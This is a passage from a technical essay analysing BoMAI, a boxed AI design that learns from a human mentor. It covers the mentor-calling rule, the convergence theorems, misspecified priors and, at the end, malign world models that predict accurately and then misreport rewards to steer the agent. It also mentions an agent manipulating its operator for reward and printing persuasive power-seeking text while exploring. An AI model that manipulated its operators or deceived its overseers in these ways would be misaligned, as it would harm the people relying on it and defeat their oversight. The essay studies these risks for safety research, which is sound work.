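BoMAI also doesn't use the mentor's choices as evidence about rewards, because multiplying the two weights treats her habits as unrelated to the rewards. A human apprentice who saw an expert choose A every time would probably guess that A is good. BoMAI has predicted all along that the mentor prints A, but it still prints B until it has seen A earn a reward. An apprentice would learn faster from a good expert, but BoMAI is less likely to pick up a bad one's mistakes, since it copies an action only if its MAP model predicts that the action will be rewarded.

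### How much of the mentor's time?

BoMAI multiplies the expected information gain by a constant, η, to get the probability of calling the mentor. In the example, it initially calls her in about one episode in four if η is 1, and one in 40 if η is 0.1. If η is 5, the product is above 1, so BoMAI calls her straight away. A designer with a patient mentor can use a large η, while a smaller one saves her time but leaves BoMAI printing B for longer.

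Changing η has the same effect as changing the base of the logarithm, so a value of η means little until the designer has also fixed the base. The expected gain of 0.25 in natural logarithms is about 0.36 in bits (base 2). If BoMAI measured its gain in bits and kept η at 1, it would call the mentor in more than one episode in three.

Cohen and colleagues call the design of this probability "surprisingly intricate" because it has to fall to zero, but not before BoMAI has learned to do as well as the mentor. The product of η and the expected gain meets this requirement in the example, where the probability stays at a quarter while BoMAI has learned nothing about A.

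In the forum discussion, Cohen mentioned an optional rule that the mentor controls the first E episodes, whatever the expected information gain. He had first hoped to choose E so that the mentor stayed in control for as long as BoMAI might be planning with a dangerous world model. This did not work, because a larger E also delays when BoMAI can accurately predict the results of its own policy, π*. BoMAI can learn from the mentor's episodes what happens when she acts, but it gets much of the evidence about π* only once π* is in control.

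### Why a human does the exploring

Besides the danger of insatiable curiosity, Cohen gave usefulness as a reason for having a human explore. BoMAI will eventually do at least as well as whatever policy does the exploring. If a program that typed random letters replaced the mentor, BoMAI would only be guaranteed to do at least as well as random typing, while a human explorer raises that minimum to human performance. When a commenter asked about putting a similar box around two AI systems that debate each other, Cohen doubted that one could get very strong results about usefulness without an explorer.

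Another commenter thought the explorer made no difference to safety. On this view, BoMAI is safe because it can always get full reward by manipulating its operator, so it never has to attempt anything harder. Letting it explore for itself would do no harm as long as it could still get full reward this way. Cohen replied that an agent choosing its own exploratory policies in any reasonable way would try every computable policy "until it dies", including the policies of every simple artificial general intelligence.

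Cohen has the stronger argument. An easy route to full reward limits what an agent does when it is trying to get reward, but exploring means doing something other than what looks most rewarding. The box and the short episodes don't make exploration safe either, because they act on BoMAI's incentives and so affect only π*. Some computable policies would print exactly the text that a power-hungry agent would print to win over its operator, so an agent that tried every policy would eventually print that text too, even if it had nothing to gain.

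Cohen and colleagues also cite practical precedents for human-guided exploration: the first expert-level programs for Go and the video game StarCraft, which both began by learning from human play. But those programs learned from records of finished games, so they are weak evidence for BoMAI's new rule for when to call the mentor.

The arrangement is somewhat circular, since building a general intelligence this way requires the mentor, who is already one. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that BoMAI calls the mentor less and less often, so one mentor could in principle serve many copies of it. Its owners could also dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with BoMAI's performance, but they would then lose any guarantee that it would keep improving.

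## What do the theorems guarantee?

Cohen and colleagues proved four theorems about how BoMAI learns. Over successive episodes, its probability of calling the mentor falls to zero. Its MAP model comes to predict accurately both what would happen if the mentor took over the next episode and what will happen if BoMAI follows its own plan. BoMAI also comes to earn at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

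The proofs don't rely on the sealed room, so the theorems would also hold for a BoMAI with an internet connection. They do require prior support, and the priors over world models and mentor policies must have finite entropy.

### A budget for information

Write p_i for the probability that BoMAI calls the mentor for episode i. The limited exploration theorem is

E[ p_0² + p_1² + p_2² + … ] ≤ η · Ent(w) / ( w(π^h) · w(μ) )

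E is the expected value in the true environment with the real mentor, and Ent(w) is the entropy of the prior over pairs of a world model and a mentor policy. The prior gives weight w(π^h) to the mentor's true policy and w(μ) to the true environment.

As in the proof for Inq, the entropy Ent(w) is an upper bound on the total information that BoMAI expects to gain. Each episode's gain is an average of log(new weight / old weight). In the sum over episodes, the new weight from one episode cancels the old weight in the next, so only the final weight and the prior weight remain. The bound follows because the final weight can't be more than 1.

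Calling the mentor uses up some of this budget. If BoMAI calls her with probability p and expects to gain IG when it does, the episode uses up p · IG on average, plus anything BoMAI learns while exploiting. Since p is at most η · IG, p² is at most η times the average amount the episode uses up. The sum of p² over all episodes is therefore at most η · Ent(w), on average under BoMAI's own beliefs.

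As with Inq, dividing by the prior weight on the truth turns this into a limit for the real world. Here the truth includes both the mentor and the environment, so dividing by w(π^h) · w(μ) gives the theorem.

In the earlier example with texts A and B, the mentor's policy of always printing A was known, and BoMAI gave the true model a weight of 0.2. The entropy is about 0.5, so with η set to 1 the bound is 0.5/0.2, or 2.5. Each episode with a call probability of at least 0.25 adds at least 0.0625 to the sum, so the expected number of such episodes is at most about 40. If BoMAI also had to learn whether the mentor prints A or B, starting from equal weights, the bound would rise to about 11.9.

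### How many calls?

The expected number of calls to the mentor is the sum of the probabilities of calling, but the theorem bounds only the sum of their squares. If the probabilities were 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their squares would sum to about 0.64, but the probabilities would sum to infinity. BoMAI would then call the mentor infinitely often, with probability 1. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so the mentor may be needed indefinitely.

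The agent calls on the mentor in a smaller and smaller share of episodes. If B is the theorem's bound, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the expected number of calls in the first N episodes to √(N · B). With a bound of 2.5, the expected number is at most 50 in the first thousand episodes and about 1,600 in the first million.

Cohen and colleagues also give a rate, o(1/√i), which means the call probability becomes negligible compared with 1/√i. In the 2020 version of the paper, they wrote that the theorem "essentially" means this holds with probability 1. In 2021, they kept the word "essentially" but applied the rate to the expected value of the call probability instead.

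The hedge is necessary because neither version strictly follows. Suppose the operator brings an unfamiliar kind of task at episodes 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on (the fourth powers), and BoMAI's probability of calling the mentor is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on at those episodes and zero at all others. The squares of these probabilities add up to about 1.64. But the probability is 1/10 at episode 10,000, which is ten times 1/√i, and at episode 100 million it is a hundred times 1/√i.

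The rate would follow if the probability never rose, but BoMAI's probability can rise. In the example, it rose from 0.25 to 0.32 after a successful call. Strictly, it follows only that the probability keeps dropping below any fixed multiple of 1/√i, though it may rise back above that multiple in between.

### Predicting what the mentor would bring about

If the mentor chooses every action in an episode, each possible full sequence of actions, observations and rewards has a probability in the true environment and a probability under the MAP model. The theorem about the mentor guarantees that, with probability 1, the largest difference between these two probabilities over all sequences shrinks to zero.

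The proof shows that BoMAI can't go on making large errors about the mentor's episodes without also going on calling her. Suppose there is a gap of ε for some record, and let z be the lowest weight that BoMAI ever gives to the true pair of environment and mentor. Then:

1. BoMAI's mixture gives the record a probability of at least z · ε. One of the two world models gives it at least ε, and the MAP model always has at least as much weight as the true one.
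2. If the record came up, the weights would shift. The ratio between the two models' weights would change by a factor of at least 1/(1 − ε), so at least one of the weights would move by z · (1 − √(1 − ε)) or more.
3. When a weight moves by s, the information gain is at least s²/2.

Multiplying these together gives a minimum for the expected information gain, and so for the probability of calling the mentor:

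p ≥ min{ 1, ½ · η · z³ · ε · (1 − √(1 − ε))² }

One factor of z in z³ comes from the chance of seeing the record, and the other two come from squaring the shift. If gaps of size ε kept appearing forever, the call probability would exceed a fixed positive number infinitely often, and the sum of its squares would be infinite, which the limited exploration theorem rules out.

This argument works only if z is above zero. A run of bad luck could keep lowering the weight BoMAI gives the truth, so Cohen and colleagues prove that 1 divided by that weight never rises on average. In the example, this quantity starts at 1/0.2 = 5. It falls to about 1.44 if A earns 1 and jumps to 37 if A earns 0, so its average is 0.9 × 1.44 + 0.1 × 37, which is still 5. With probability 1, a positive quantity that never rises on average settles at a finite value, so the truth's weight can't sink to zero. By a standard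 inequality, the chance that the weight ever falls below a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 per cent.

A small gap can be misleading when the texts are long, because the theorem compares one record at a time. Two models could each assign equal probability to a million different operator replies, with no replies in common, and the gap for any single record would be at most one in a million. This doesn't matter in the limit, because the number of possible records is finite, but it may matter for a very long time before that.

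The theorem also covers only what the mentor might do, so a false belief about a text she would never print can escape it.

### Predicting the results of its own plan

The theorem about BoMAI's exploiting policy, π*, has the same form, but its proof barely uses the mentor. Hutter had proved in 2009 that if an observer of any sequence of events always predicts with the current MAP model, the predictions approach the truth, as long as the true model had some prior weight.

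Cohen and colleagues imagine an outsider who watches everything BoMAI does, starts with the same world models and weights, and knows how BoMAI chooses. The outsider always has the same MAP model as BoMAI, so by Hutter's theorem that model comes to predict BoMAI's actual behaviour, which is a mixture of π* and the mentor. Once the probability of calling the mentor falls below 1/2, BoMAI follows π* more than half the time, so any error about π* is at most twice the error about the mixture and must also go to zero.

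The theorem guarantees only on-policy accuracy. In the example, BoMAI meets that standard from the first episode, even though it wrongly prints B, because both of its models are correct about B.

### Matching the mentor

The remaining theorem, on reward, follows from the other three. In the long run:

- the true value of BoMAI's plan is close to the MAP model's estimate of it;
- that estimate is at least as high as the MAP model's estimate for the mentor, because BoMAI picks the plan with the highest estimate;
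- the MAP model's estimate for the mentor is close to her true value.

If both estimates are within 0.05 of the truth, for instance, BoMAI's plan is worth at most 0.1 less than letting the mentor take over. The errors shrink to zero, so this shortfall does too. With probability 1, for any given positive amount, BoMAI falls short of the mentor by more than that amount in only finitely many episodes, though this result puts no limit on how many.

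Cohen and colleagues call this the Human-Level Intelligence Theorem. The minimum it sets depends on the mentor. If the mentor always prints B, the minimum is 0.5, even though A is worth 0.9. They expect BoMAI to do far better than its mentor, because they doubt that any person learns everything that can be learned from ordinary observations. They suggest that with enough data about cancer, it could propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor wasn't very good at studying cancer. They present this as speculation, and none of the theorems supports it.

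The theorem compares BoMAI and the mentor from the same history, so damage BoMAI has already done counts against both. The comparison also uses the operator's scores, which may not reflect how good the work is.

Owners who dismiss the mentor once they are satisfied lose the guarantee of further improvement, and BoMAI's performance could also get worse. Suppose that, in the example, they dismiss her after one successful call, when BoMAI gives the true model a weight of 0.69 and has started printing A. If zeros ever outnumber ones among the later results, the weight falls back to 0.2, BoMAI returns to B, and no later episode will reveal the mistake. The chance of this is one in nine. If the mentor were still available, BoMAI would eventually recover.

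### How long is the long run?

None of the theorems gives a date by which its guarantee will hold. The minimum probability that BoMAI calls the mentor depends on z, the lowest weight BoMAI ever gives the true model. BoMAI can't calculate z without knowing which of its models is true, so, as Cohen and colleagues point out, it can't determine how its expected information gain limits its prediction error. If BoMAI rarely calls the mentor, it may have learned what she can teach it, or it may give the true model very little weight.

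The minimum call probability can be far below the actual one. At the start of the example, the minimum is about 0.001 and the actual probability is 0.25. But the proof guarantees only the minimum, which shrinks quickly. With η at 1, a prediction error of 0.1 and a weight on the truth that never falls below 0.01, BoMAI is guaranteed to call the mentor with a probability of only about one in 7.6 billion. Even if the squares of the call probabilities could add up to no more than 2.5, BoMAI could have over 10²⁰ episodes with errors that large, which would take more than four trillion years at one episode per second.

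The prior weights could make the limit on calls to the mentor much weaker. BoMAI's prior multiplies a world model's weight by a constant β, between 0 and 1, for every cell of memory the model needs during an episode. Suppose β is 1/2 and the true environment needs a million cells, or 125 kilobytes, which is little memory for modelling a room with a person in it. The true environment's weight is then below 10 to the power of −301,000. The limited exploration theorem divides by this weight, so its limit on the number of calls is lower than the number of episodes only after more than 10 to the power of 301,000 episodes, unless η is similarly tiny. The argument that BoMAI becomes unambitious requires a small β, which lowers the weight even further.

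*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gives a rate for a later agent, which plans with the Bayes mixture and calls its mentors at random on a fixed timetable, as well as whenever its prospects look poor. In all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T timesteps, the agent's expected future reward is close to or higher than its best mentor's. The bound grows with the logarithm of 1/w(μ), whereas BoMAI's grows with 1/w(μ) itself. For a weight of 2^−1,000,000, the logarithm is about 693,000.

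This is a large improvement, but the theorem still isn't useful for a complicated world. With that weight and a single mentor, one term is so large that the bound is uninformative for the first 10²² timesteps, even if the worst reward the agent can imagine is only −1. The agent also keeps calling its mentors forever, because its timetable sets the probability of a call at timestep t to t^(−1/3), and these probabilities add up to infinity. Ebtekar and Cohen still assume that the true environment is one of the agent's world models.

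### What prior support asks for

All four theorems require the prior to give the true world model a weight above zero. The bound in the limited exploration theorem divides by this prior weight. The theorem about the mentor requires the weight to stay above zero, and Hutter's theorem about MAP prediction requires it to start above zero. The reward theorem depends on the other three.

This requirement is a strong one for BoMAI. The true environment includes everything that affects what the operator types and the scores he gives, including the room, his mood and, because he goes home between episodes, the rest of the world. The mentor's true policy, which includes how she would respond to any possible history, has to be on BoMAI's other list of hypotheses. If the world and the mentor are computable, including every computable function in both lists meets the requirement.

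But BoMAI is itself part of that world, and a world model may not be able to describe a world that contains BoMAI. BoMAI avoids one version of this problem because its world models take its actions as given and predict only the observations and rewards that follow. The true environment can therefore be on the list even if no program on the list could compute BoMAI's actions.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show what can go wrong without this separation. They study a version of AIXI that uses the same set of programs to predict both its own actions and its observations, and place it in an environment that simply echoes each action back. For some sequences of actions, the probability that this agent gives to the whole run of correct echoes falls to zero, although a child could guess them. An agent that takes its actions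 as given, as AIXI and BoMAI do, always keeps that probability above some fixed positive number. (Wyeth and Hutter choose the worst possible actions, and the agent might never choose them itself.)

The separation doesn't help if something in the world computes what BoMAI will do. Suppose the operator runs a second copy of BoMAI and gives a reward only when the two print different texts. The true environment then contains BoMAI. Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its own set, so none of its world models can contain AIXI. BoMAI searches an infinite set of models for the most probable one, so it probably has the same problem.

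Sharing one mentor among many copies of BoMAI could have a similar effect. If she picks up ideas from one copy and uses them with another, her policy partly depends on what BoMAI prints.

Any BoMAI that somebody could build would have too small a set of world models. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that the real world contains the agent and other systems at least as complex, so no set of hypotheses small enough to compute with can be expected to describe it completely. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) similarly argues that, for learning in general, assuming the truth is in the set works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment. A buildable BoMAI would therefore satisfy prior support, the assumption that its set contains the true world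 model, only in a toy world.

### If the truth isn't in the set

Much depends on this, as a small change to the example shows. BoMAI still has two world models, but now each is wrong about one of the texts.

| | Chance that A earns 1 | Chance that B earns 1 | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| True environment | 0.9 | 0.5 | not in the set |
| Optimistic model | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.001 |
| Pessimistic model | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.999 |

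BoMAI plans with the pessimistic model and prints B. The mentor would print A, as before, and BoMAI starts with about a one in 570 chance of calling her. But each time BoMAI prints B, the result tends to favour the pessimistic model, which is right about B. The odds on the optimistic model typically halve about every 34 episodes, and the chance of a call falls with them. BoMAI has roughly an 80 per cent chance of never calling the mentor. In that case, its estimate of what she would earn stays at 0.1, when the true value is 0.9.

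If the true environment replaced the optimistic model, with the same weight of 0.001, printing B would provide no evidence against the truth. The chance of a call would stay at one in 570 until BoMAI called the mentor, which it would eventually do with probability 1. A low prior weight on the truth delays the correction, but if the truth is missing altogether, BoMAI can become increasingly certain of a false model from evidence unrelated to its mistake. Aryal and colleagues warn that Bayesian methods can produce "confidently wrong posteriors".

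BoMAI can also fail in the opposite way, by never ceasing to call the mentor. Suppose it is right about B, but its two models give A a 0.9 and a 0.1 chance of earning 1, when the true chance is 0.5. Each success cancels a failure, so the models' weights never settle. The call probability keeps returning to 0.25 or more, and the sum of its squares is infinite.

Some guarantees hold even if no hypothesis in the set is true. *Misspecified Universal Learning* (2026) compares a predictor with the best hypothesis in its set and finds that a Bayesian mixture does best in the worst case. This is of limited use to BoMAI, which plans with the MAP model, not the mixture. Even the best hypothesis may be a bad guide to action, because it is only the best at predicting the data BoMAI has collected. If the agent only ever prints B, for example, the pessimistic model is the best in the set.

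### Larger sets and vaguer hypotheses

One possible repair is to enlarge the set until it includes worlds that contain agents like this one. This raises what game theorists call the grain of truth problem. Each player's set of beliefs must give some weight to what the other players will actually do, while those players are also reasoning about that player. For a long time, the literature offered only solutions for small sets and several proofs of impossibility.

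In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) construct a set that contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who hold beliefs over that same set. They use a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that gives programs one consistent set of answers about the behaviour of other programs, including programs that consult the device themselves. An ordinary program can approximate these answers as closely as one likes, but cannot determine how close it has come.

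Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the same approach for agents that predict their own actions as well as everything else. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent, and the hypothesis set contains every computable universe. If the true universe is in the set, the agents' predictions converge to the truth, even when other agents are also learning.

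BoMAI's four theorems would carry over to a set like this, because their proofs don't use computability and need only a countable set with finite entropy that contains the truth. But a world containing a second BoMAI would be in the set only if BoMAI's own behaviour were. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the set includes the behaviour of players who plan with the full mixture or use Thompson sampling, whereas BoMAI plans with a single MAP model. Larger sets help the idealized agent but not one that could be built, because these agents need unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter call the main, serious limitation of the version of AIXI built on reflective oracles.

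The other repair, described in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, is to let each hypothesis specify only part of the environment. An adversary may fill in the rest in any way that fits. One hypothesis about BoMAI's operator might be that he gives A at least 0.6 on average, leaving his mood and what he reads at home unspecified. The set still has to contain a true hypothesis, but a true partial description is much easier to include than a complete simulation of the world.

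In the version of infra-Bayesianism that Aryal and colleagues use, an agent judges each action by its worst outcome among the possibilities that a hypothesis leaves open. They built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for simple problems in which the situation never changes from one choice to the next. When part of the environment had no known probabilities, the agent's worst-case losses were lower than those of standard reinforcement learning agents. These problems are much simpler than dealing with a human operator, and better worst-case performance may mean worse average performance.

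BoMAI also couldn't adopt such hypotheses without giving up its rule for calling the mentor. To calculate expected information gain, it needs a definite probability for every way a mentored episode might go, and these hypotheses, by design, don't provide one.

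## Which false beliefs does the mentor correct, and which does the agent find out by itself?

Suppose from here on that the true environment is in BoMAI's set of world models. The mentor still can't correct every false belief, because she shows BoMAI only the results of her own actions. BoMAI discovers some of the other errors by acting on them, and it may never discover the rest.

The table sorts the errors in a simple case. Episodes last one timestep, and the mentor always prints text A, which BoMAI knows. BoMAI gives a weight of 0.2 to the true model and 0.8 to a false one. The models agree that one of the two texts earns a reward of 1 half the time, but for the other text one model gives the chance as 0.9 and the other as 0.1. (This example and the later ones are illustrations that follow from Cohen and colleagues' published definitions. The papers themselves don't contain them.)

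| The false model's error | Chance of calling the mentor (η = 1) | BoMAI's own choice | Who reveals the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underrates A | 0.25 | B | The mentor |
| Overrates A | 0.25 | A | The mentor or BoMAI |
| Overrates B | 0 | B | BoMAI |
| Underrates B | 0 | A | Perhaps nobody |

### What the mentor can expose

The chance of a call depends on how far the models disagree about the results of the mentor's actions. For Inq's expeditions, Cohen and colleagues use an identity that also holds for a mentor whose policy BoMAI knows:

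IG = Σ w(ν) · KL(ν ‖ ξ)

Here ξ is the Bayes mixture, and the KL divergence measures how much each model's predictions about the mentored episode differ from the mixture's. If the false model underrates A, the true model contributes 0.2 × 0.92 and the false one 0.8 × 0.08, which add up to the 0.25 in the table. Overrating A by the same amount gives the same total. Disagreement about B doesn't affect the sum.

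Any error about text A keeps BoMAI calling the mentor until the evidence corrects it. A wrong belief about which text the mentor prints has the same effect, because the expected information gain also covers her policy. If the false model overrates A, BoMAI doesn't need her to correct it, because it prints A on its own and sees the poor results.

The mentor's help matters most when the false model underrates A, because BoMAI then avoids the text that would correct it. As before, an unlucky first result raises the average wait for the next call from 4 episodes to 22. The wait then grows to about 186, and roughly ninefold with each further net failure. Each of those failures is also about nine times less likely than the last, so each adds a similar amount to the average time before BoMAI corrects the error. These amounts add up without limit, so the average time is infinite, even though BoMAI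 corrects the error with probability 1.

### Overrated actions

Now suppose that the false model overrates B. Both models give A a 0.5 chance of earning 1, while B has a 0.1 chance in the true model and a 0.9 chance in the false one. The mentor would print A, and the result would give no evidence about which model is true, so BoMAI never calls her. Its MAP model is the false one, so it prints B.

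B then earns 0 nine times in ten. When it does, Bayes' rule multiplies the true model's weight by 0.9 and the false model's by 0.1, which gives 0.18 and 0.08. The false model's normalized weight is then about 0.31, so the true model becomes the MAP model and BoMAI switches to A. If B happens to earn 1, the false model's weight rises to about 0.97, and BoMAI keeps printing B until zeros outnumber ones. On average, BoMAI switches after 1.25 episodes and loses half a unit of reward.

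BoMAI corrects this error quickly because it tests the error every time it exploits. Even if the true model started with a weight of only 0.001, BoMAI would abandon B after about five episodes on average. If BoMAI instead underrated A, and the true model started with the same weight, it would wait hundreds of episodes before first calling the mentor.

BoMAI also tends to pick out overestimates, because it prints whichever text its MAP model rates highest. If the model makes errors in both directions about many texts, the top-rated one is probably overrated. Some overestimates do survive. For example, a false model that gave B a 0.4 chance would go untested, because BoMAI would still prefer A. But that error doesn't change what BoMAI does, so the model isn't misleading.

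Here BoMAI learns only what it needs for its next decision. Once it switches to A, neither it nor the mentor prints B again, and the false model keeps its weight of 0.31 indefinitely. By contrast, Cohen and colleagues explain that a Thompson sampling agent eventually draws any model that falsely implies a better policy, and then tries that policy. In this case, it would initially draw the false model nearly a third of the time, and it would keep testing B until the model's weight fell to almost nothing.

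### When the test is the disaster

A quick correction is no use if the agent can't survive the test. Suppose A is the main road and B is the frozen lake. The true model gives the commuter a 0.1 chance of reaching the other side of the lake, and the false one gives a 0.9 chance. The mentor is a sensible driver who always takes the main road, so letting her drive would reveal nothing about the ice. A commuter who planned like BoMAI would drive onto the lake on the first morning and very likely fall through. Bayes' rule would then lower the false model's weight to 0.31, as before, but the commuter would not be alive to switch to the main road.

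A false model is especially dangerous for a planner that looks only at today's trip. The commuter has some chance of drowning under both models, but BoMAI ignores the rewards it would lose in later episodes, while Mentee counts them. Suppose that each day's reward counts for nine tenths as much as the previous day's, and that drowning ends all reward in both models. The main road is then worth 0.5 as a discounted average, and no plan that starts with the lake is worth more than about 0.41, so Mentee stays on the road even though its most probable model is false.

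Far-sighted planning makes Mentee cautious here only because the false model assigns the crossing a substantial risk. If the model gave the crossing a 0.99 chance of success, Mentee would value driving across the lake every day at about 0.73. It would then abandon the main road, with no more help from the mentor than BoMAI had.

### How a safe action can discredit a dangerous belief

The mentor may discredit the false model without driving on the ice herself. A world model makes predictions about every action, and a wrong prediction about one lowers the model's weight for all of them.

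Suppose the mentor stops by the lake on her way to the main road and drops a rock on the ice. The rock goes through in the true model but not in the false one. One mentored trip would therefore show which model is right, so the expected information gain is the whole entropy of the weights, about 0.50. With η = 1, the mentor dropping her rock and the commuter driving onto the lake are about equally likely on the first morning. With η = 2, the mentor is certain to go first, and the commuter never drives on the ice.

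Even this best case for the mentor depends on the prior. The agent's set includes a third model in which the ice breaks under a rock but holds a car, so seeing the rock go through is no evidence against it. If this model started with a weight of 0.01, the true model would easily outweigh it after the rock went through. If it started with 0.3 and the true model with 0.2, it would still outweigh the true model, and the commuter would drive onto the lake after seeing the rock sink.

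BoMAI's prior favours models that need few computation states and little memory. An exception for cars probably takes extra code, which would make the third model less likely, but the theorems don't rule it out. The mentor supplies evidence about the rock, but the agent's conclusion about the car depends on its prior.

Cohen and colleagues rely on something similar when they discuss BoMAI's early episodes, before their long-run results apply. Opening the door early ends the rewards for the episode, and they expect BoMAI to learn this quickly. They note that mentored episodes could reinforce the lesson, presumably if the mentor prints texts that send the operator out of the room. This lesson can safely be repeated because a wasted episode does no lasting damage, whereas nobody could teach the danger of the lake by repeated demonstration.

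### Underrated actions that nobody takes

When B is underrated, it really has a 0.9 chance of earning 1, but the false model gives it a 0.1 chance. Neither BoMAI nor the mentor prints B, so the weights never change. BoMAI goes on earning 0.5 per episode when it could earn 0.9, a loss that is safe but goes undetected.

Mentee might find out by itself that B is better, because it plans for more than one episode. With the same discounting as before, trying B once and keeping to it only if it earns 1 is worth about 0.512, slightly more than the 0.5 for always choosing A, so Mentee tries B. But there is a one in nine chance that zeros will at some point outnumber ones, and Mentee then no longer expects another try to be worthwhile and never tries B again.

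So the same error can be permanent in one agent and probably temporary in the other, although neither has a mentor who can correct it. If Mentee discovers how good B is, it will be because of its planning and its prior. With a weight of 0.1 on the true model instead of 0.2, it would never have tried B.

### Two policies, and no others

The theorems about prediction cover only the mentor's policy and the agent's exploiting policy. An error about any other policy can last forever, unless the model's other mistakes reveal it or the agent adopts that policy. A separate problem is that a false model may predict accurately for a long time before it goes wrong.

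The mentor doesn't demonstrate even her own policy from every position. She controls an entire episode or none of it, so BoMAI learns what happens when she acts from the beginning. Suppose episodes last two timesteps and BoMAI always opens with B. The mentor never opens with B, but if she had to continue from there, she would print C, which would earn full reward. BoMAI may go on underrating C after B because she never gets the chance to print it there.

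Mentee can hand control to the mentor at any timestep, including just after a B of its own. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's mixture comes to predict what would happen over any fixed number of steps if the mentor took over from the agent's current situation. The mentor can therefore correct beliefs about situations she would never have entered herself, provided the agent is still intact when she takes over.

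Inq has neither restriction, because it doesn't depend on anyone else's habits. It would try an underrated B just for the information. If a false model still had a weight of 0.31, Inq would go back to B until that weight approached zero, since there would still be something to learn.

Inq would eventually correct every belief in the table this way, as long as it survived. It would also find out about the lake by driving on it.

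### A more adventurous mentor

A mentor with more varied habits could help BoMAI learn some of what Inq learns. Suppose she prints the underrated B with probability q and A otherwise, and BoMAI knows this. The expected gain from a call is 0.25 × q, so BoMAI calls her with that probability, and she then prints B with probability q. The chance that an episode tests B is therefore 0.25 × q². If she prints B one time in ten, the first test takes about 400 episodes on average. If she prints it one time in a hundred, the average rises a hundredfold, to about 40,000, because BoMAI also calls her less often.

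Variety in the mentor's actions can raise BoMAI's eventual performance while lowering the minimum that the reward theorem guarantees. If a mentor picks among ten texts at random, and one earns 0.9 on average while the others earn 0.1, her own average is 0.18. She prints each text a tenth of the time, so BoMAI's predictions about her whole policy can't become accurate unless its predictions about each text do too. BoMAI can then pick the best text and earn 0.9 on average.

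This works less well for longer plans. If the mentor picks texts at random, each of the 100,000 possible sequences of five texts comes up on average once in 100,000 mentored episodes. Inq would search for the most informative sequence, but a random mentor finds it only by chance. A mentor with some sense of which sequences are promising would do better, though BoMAI would then not learn about the sequences she thought unpromising.

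The variety takes up the mentor's time and reduces the agent's reward. At q = 0.1, she tests B in about one of every ten appearances, and each appearance uses up an episode. Safety is a more serious problem. If she has even a small fixed chance of driving onto the lake whenever she takes over, and the agent never stops calling her (which the theorems allow), she will eventually do it. Her policy can vary freely among actions with reversible consequences, but it must give a truly irreversible disaster zero probability.

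Cohen and colleagues gave Mentee a mentor of this kind in their grid-world with traps. Each square had a 0.2 chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred to it in about 7 per cent of timesteps and earned more than the mentor did, averaged over 20 simulations. Moving at random earns little reward, but it explores fairly thoroughly, at least on a small grid. The mentor also tended to lead Mentee away from a reward dispenser that Mentee had already found, and Mentee was slow to return because its planning was approximate.

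The experiment avoids the hardest part of the trade-off because its mentor already knew where every trap was, whereas a human mentor has to guess. If she avoids everything that might be a trap, she also avoids some harmless actions, which the agent may go on underrating. If she avoids only what she recognizes as dangerous, she may lead the agent into a trap.

The mentor's caution also leaves Mentee with no direct evidence about the trapped squares. In the experiment, Mentee was cautious anyway because its prior gave each square equal chances of being empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. A one in four chance of −30 for ever far outweighs anything a dispenser could offer, which should keep an exact planner off squares that nobody has tested. Under a prior where unknown squares were probably harmless, Mentee could have entered the squares its mentor was avoiding.

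*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) also relies on an advisor to limit an agent's losses in environments with traps, but it uses a different rule for deciding which actions to hand over. According to Cohen and colleagues, its result requires an advisor who always has some chance of picking the best action. This condition requires less variety, since the advisor can ignore any number of bad actions. But it would exclude the mentor who always prints A when B is better, and nobody can check it without already knowing which action is best.

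Kosoy's analysis also covers only finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses. In a small world the same situation can recur, so an advisor who has a 1 per cent chance of making the right choice may get many opportunities to make it. In the environments of Inq, BoMAI and Mentee, a situation may arise only once, and if the advisor doesn't make the right choice then, the agent may never see it.

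## Can a world model that waits before it lies escape correction?

Every false model considered so far has been wrong from the first episode. Suppose instead that a model makes the same predictions as the true one until some later date, and only then makes a false prediction that changes what BoMAI does. Bayes' rule can't penalize the model before that date.

Philosophers know this problem from Nelson Goodman's "grue" riddle. Something is grue if people examine it before a certain date and find it green, or if they don't examine it by then and it is blue. Until that date, every green emerald people examine fits "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". Nobody means any harm by the grue hypothesis, but the worry about BoMAI is that someone might deliberately choose when a world model starts making false predictions.

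### Reasoners inside a model

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had raised this worry in an earlier post about universal priors, which give some weight to every computable hypothesis and more weight to those with shorter programs. He and Wei Dai, a computer scientist, then pressed it on Cohen in the discussion under *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Pieced together from their comments and Cohen's own summary, the argument goes as follows:

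1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes with simple rules, like those of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off.
2. Intelligent life evolves in some of these universes.
3. The inhabitants work out that one part of their universe serves as the program's output, and that an agent somewhere may be using this output as predictions. They take control of it.
4. They study the agent's world and predict it accurately, so their program keeps pace with the truth.
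5. When the agent faces a decision they care about, they misreport the rewards so that it does what they want.

The scenario doesn't require aliens. Dai thought that if the prior penalized computation moderately, the leading model might be an artificial intelligence written directly into the program, with no need to simulate evolution. Both kinds of model are called malign.

### Why early exploration doesn't help

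Suppose that BoMAI has two world models left, a true one with a weight of 0.4 and a malign one with a weight of 0.6. Text A always earns a reward of 0.5, and text B always earns 0. Both models predict these rewards, except that the malign model predicts 0 for A and 1 for B in episode 1,001. B would persuade the operator to do something disastrous. BoMAI knows that the mentor always prints A.

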